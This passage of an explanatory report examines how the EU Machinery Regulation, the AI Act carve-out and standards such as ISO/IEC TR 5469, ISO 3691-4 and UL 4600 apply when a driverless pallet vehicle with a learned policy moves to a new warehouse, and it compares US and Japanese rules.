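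Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, takes the broad view, which includes pre-trained networks and even reinforcement-learning policies that developers freeze after training. It cites no specific legal authority for this view and it sells assessments, so its opinion shouldn't count for much by itself.

A better argument for the broad view is that the narrow one leaves almost no products in the category. The regulation already prohibits changes during a machine's learning phase that could create a hazard. In its own testing, DGUV similarly requires that continuously learning systems have no dangerous influence on safety functions. Few makers would use a model that keeps learning to stop a truck, and legislators would have little reason to create a compulsory procedure for a product that hardly exists.

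Lawyers and engineers haven't settled whether machine learning alone is enough for a system to count as AI under the regulation. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) treats self-evolving behavior and machine learning as two elements of what the regulation means by AI, which suggests that machine learning alone isn't enough. A German document published through the science news service idw reports that many specialists want the term clarified.

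The Commission's guide to the regulation may help, but it won't be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a compliance company's page last updated on 11 November 2026, reports that the Commission has released four chapters, covering control-system safety and protection against corruption; seating and restraints; vibration; and overhead power lines. In October the editorial group had not yet fully approved the drafts on AI safety functions, and the notes on autonomous mobile machines were unfinished.

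Until the question is settled, a maker is safer planning on the broad reading, because paying for an unnecessary examination is a smaller mistake than selling machines without a compulsory assessment.

### When a change makes somebody the manufacturer

A person who substantially modifies a machine takes on the duties of its manufacturer, including a new conformity assessment. Private users who modify their own machines for their own use are exempt. The European Union defines a substantial modification through several conditions, and a change has to meet all of them:

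1. Someone changes the machine "by physical or digital means" after it has gone on sale or into service.
2. The change is "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer".
3. It affects safety "by creating a new hazard, or by increasing an existing risk".
4. The hazard or risk requires new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or additional measures for stability or mechanical strength.

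Moving the vehicle to B without altering it does not seem to meet the first condition, even if the floors are very different. Loading a map of B is a digital change, but the maker of a driverless truck will normally have planned for it.

Suppose the owner raises the top speed at B from 1.5 to 2 metres per second, a change the maker did not plan. The stopping distance on the wet ramp grows from 58 centimetres to just over a metre. If the existing scanner can't detect people far enough ahead, the owner needs a new one and has to change the safety controller to use it. The speed increase then meets all four conditions, so the owner becomes the manufacturer.

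Retraining is harder to classify. Suppose the owner retrains the policy on data from B without involving the maker, and the rate of dropped pallets doubles from 1 to 2 per thousand missions. The change is digital, not planned by the maker, and dangerous, but the fourth condition may not be met if the owner can address the danger by closing the aisle to people or going back to the old policy. A retrained policy could make the vehicle much more dangerous without triggering a new assessment. This looks like a weakness in the definition, which legislators wrote with guards and frames in mind.

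Updates that the maker plans in advance don't count as substantial modifications, although according to the recitals the original risk assessment should cover them. The law doesn't specify how detailed the plan has to be, and a plan as vague as "we will retrain the policy from time to time" would cover almost any update. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) raises the same problem with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act's conformity procedures are based on a test at one point in time, and the Commission hasn't addressed whether unpredictable drift within set bounds counts as "foreseen".

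### Out of the AI Act's direct regime

The 2024 AI Act sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including some AI safety components in products such as machines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, exempts machinery from the direct application of those requirements. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

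The new rules have to reflect the AI Act's provisions, including those on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents. The maker's duty to monitor products after sale could matter most for the move to B. If makers had to log failures together with the conditions at each site, they would build the records owners now lack. The Act's accuracy requirement sets no numerical limit, so the machinery rules may not set one either.

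The argument for the change is that one machine shouldn't need two assessments. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives the example of a vision system that detects people. Without the change, its maker might have had to assess the AI component under the AI Act and then the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. In principle, a single assessment now replaces the two, though EUROGIP adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

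The European Trade Union Confederation objects. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI brake doesn't recognize a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, and which leaves no record of why. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that workers now have to wait for replacement rules whose content nobody knows. Makers can use standards written for the AI Act until those rules arrive, but Ståhl and Romani argue that a standard can't create a legal duty, only explain how to meet one.

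They are right about duplication. The recitals of the 2026 law list three articles of the AI Act that let companies combine its checks with existing ones. Their claim of a two-year gap is less convincing, because the same law postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for all products of this type to 2 August 2028. Even if machinery had stayed in the direct regime, those requirements wouldn't have applied before then. Workers lose a year of protection compared with the original date of August 2027, and they will lose more if the Commission is late or writes weaker rules.

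The dispute over frozen models also matters here, because under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, a safety component in a product is high-risk only if the product law also requires an outside assessment. If frozen models don't need one, the 2028 requirements may not apply to them either. Most learned safety functions could therefore fall outside the safeguards even if the Commission carries over every one.

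### What the technical standards specify

Makers usually show compliance through standards. ISO/IEC's technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, is the most direct attempt to fit learned components into those standards. Besides usage levels A1, C and D, it defines level A2 for AI that works inside a safety system without making its decisions, for example in diagnostics. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only as a tool to develop the system.

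The report combines these levels with three technology classes. Engineers can develop and check a Class I component fully under existing functional safety standards. Those standards aren't enough for Class II, but engineers can identify further methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For Class III, nobody knows of a sufficient set of methods. A small fitted model with a few physical inputs might belong to Class I or II. A policy that drives from camera images would be hard to place in either of those classes if it had to protect people, but the pallet vehicle's policy is at level C as long as the conventional stop protects them.

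TR 5469 is guidance, so a system cannot fail to comply with it. ISO/IEC's planned successor, TS 22440, was still in draft in 2025 and is meant to contain requirements as well as guidance and worked examples. A requirement to justify a component's class would help certifiers, but it wouldn't by itself establish how many trials a new site needs.

The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, appeared in a new edition in 2025. Its first part is for robot makers and its second is for integrators, the companies that build a robot into a working installation. The standard sets performance levels for specified safety functions and describes how to measure the force and pressure of contact between a robot and a person. It also requires the integrator to assess the risks of each application. This requirement covers new sites in a sense, but it relies on the integrator's judgement and doesn't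 use the robot's failure record from other sites. The 2025 American version, ANSI/A3 R15.06, adopts both international parts. A planned third part is for users, who are the most likely to move a robot.

The pallet vehicle falls under the driverless-truck standard, ISO 3691-4, instead. It sets performance levels and requirements for preparing the zones where trucks operate, such as the clearance between a truck and fixed structures. The owner of B would have to check the zone requirements, but correct markings don't ensure that an aisle isn't slippery.

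UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, first appeared in 2020 and has mainly influenced driverless cars. It requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe in its intended environment. The developer, not the standard, sets the failure rate and the number of test miles, and has to defend both to an independent assessor.

UL 4600 comes closer than the others to addressing a change of site because it requires developers to monitor whether the assumptions in their safety case remain true. A safety case for the vehicle at A might assume that at most 5% of missions cross wet floors. At B the figure is 30%, so an indicator tracking it would show a breach on the first wet day, and the developer would have to revise the safety case. Monitoring covers only the assumptions that developers wrote down, so it would miss a slippery floor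 coating if the safety case never mentioned coatings.

### An audit based on random samples

The certification company TÜV AUSTRIA and machine-learning researchers at the University of Linz have developed a scheme that does require statistical evidence. Winter, Eder and colleagues described its first version in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Nessler, Doms and Hochreiter set out its statistical core in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023). They ask for three things:

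1. The developer defines the application domain as a probability distribution, precisely enough that a tester can draw samples from it.
2. The developer sets a minimum performance that reflects the risk of each kind of error.
3. A tester checks that performance on independent random samples from the domain.

For warehouse B, the domain might be all missions in a year, with 65% on dry level floors, 30% on wet ones and 5% on the ramp. The tester would pick missions at random from the whole year, or at least match its mix of seasons, rather than take the first 300 in a dry week. If the owner wanted to use the result at warehouse C, they could use the definition to check whether C was inside the tested domain, which none of the standards above makes possible.

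Setting the minimum performance requires as much care as sampling. If the only requirement were an overall dangerous failure rate below 1%, a policy that failed on one ramp mission in ten could pass, because ramp failures would add only 0.5 percentage points to the overall rate. The developer should set a separate limit for the ramp. To check it, the tester would need many more ramp missions than a random sample of B's traffic contains.

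Nessler and colleagues criticize the AI Act and the standards being written for it because they don't require such testing. Without it, they argue, a conformity assessment can create false trust. The criticism applies equally to the Machinery Regulation. But such testing still needs a large number of trials when failures are rare.

Although their scheme addresses the right statistical question, Winter and colleagues acknowledged that their first audit catalogue covered only low-risk uses of supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. They considered fully autonomous robots in spaces shared with people to be some way from certification.

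| Document | Maximum failure rate | Test method | Rule for a new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | None | Maker describes its own | Maker designs for the areas and conditions in its instructions |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | None of its own | Suggests methods | None |
| ISO 10218 and R15.06 | Performance levels for safety functions | Includes contact force and pressure | Integrator assesses each application |
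| ISO 3691-4 | Performance levels for safety functions | Includes detection of people | Requirements for operating zones |
| UL 4600 | Developer sets and defends it | Developer chooses and defends it | Safety case has to cover the new environment |
| TÜV AUSTRIA scheme | Depends on the risk of the application | Independent random samples | A new domain needs a new sample |

### The United States and Japan

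The United States has no general procedure for makers to assess industrial machines before selling them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers, who must keep workplaces free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. Standards such as R15.06 are voluntary, although inspectors can use them as evidence that an industry recognizes a hazard.

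An American owner could therefore move the vehicle from A to B without a new certificate, but would be responsible if B's ramp were an obvious danger. Under OSHA's rule on powered industrial trucks, users also need the manufacturer's written approval for modifications that affect capacity and safe operation. If that covers retraining a policy, the rule is in one way stricter than the European definition, because it applies whether or not the change requires new guards.

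Japan also puts the duty on employers, and its rules come closer to explicitly covering a move to a new site. Under the ordinance on industrial safety and health, employers should assess risks when they introduce or change equipment or working methods, and when workplace hazards change or may change. A move to a wetter warehouse with a ramp would qualify. However, for most hazards the law only requires employers to make an effort to carry out the assessment.

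### Who has to reassess when the machine moves

In the EU, the answer depends on what else changes along with the address.

| What happens at warehouse B | Who reassesses |
|---|---|
| The vehicle arrives unchanged, and B fits the maker's instructions | The employer |
| The vehicle arrives unchanged, but the instructions exclude ramps | The employer, who should keep it off the ramp unless the maker extends the permitted use |
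| The maker supplies a retrained policy that it had planned for | The maker, and a notified body if its certificate covers the policy |
| An integrator links the vehicle, doors and conveyors into one controlled system | The integrator, as manufacturer of the whole assembly |
| The owner makes a substantial modification | The owner, as manufacturer |

The employer's duty in the top row comes from a 2009 EU directive on work equipment, which requires employers to choose equipment that suits the conditions and hazards of the workplace. If the equipment's safety depends on its installation, a competent person must inspect it after assembly "at a new site or in a new location". A driverless vehicle needs little assembly, but its chargers, maps, detection zones and supervision all depend on the building, so there is a good case for applying the inspection rule to it.

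This inspection has to show that the equipment is correctly installed and works properly. A competent person could meet that requirement by checking the scanner, the emergency stop and the brakes on the ramp. Those checks would catch the longer stopping distance, but they wouldn't reveal that a learned policy fails once in 200 wet missions.

The employer also depends on the maker for information that the law doesn't clearly guarantee. The instructions have to describe the intended areas of use, but they don't have to say how many missions the policy completed in each condition. The technical documents may contain those figures. National authorities can demand the documents, while a customer generally has to get the figures by contract.

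The Machinery Regulation covers machines that are new to the EU market, including second-hand ones from outside it. A vehicle sold in Germany in 2026 and moved to a French warehouse in 2028 would normally stay under the old directive, so the new rules for autonomous machines would not apply. If warehouse A were in Switzerland, the same used vehicle could count as new on arrival in France, and its importer would have to make sure that it met the current rules. A change from dry floors to wet ones does not trigger this check.
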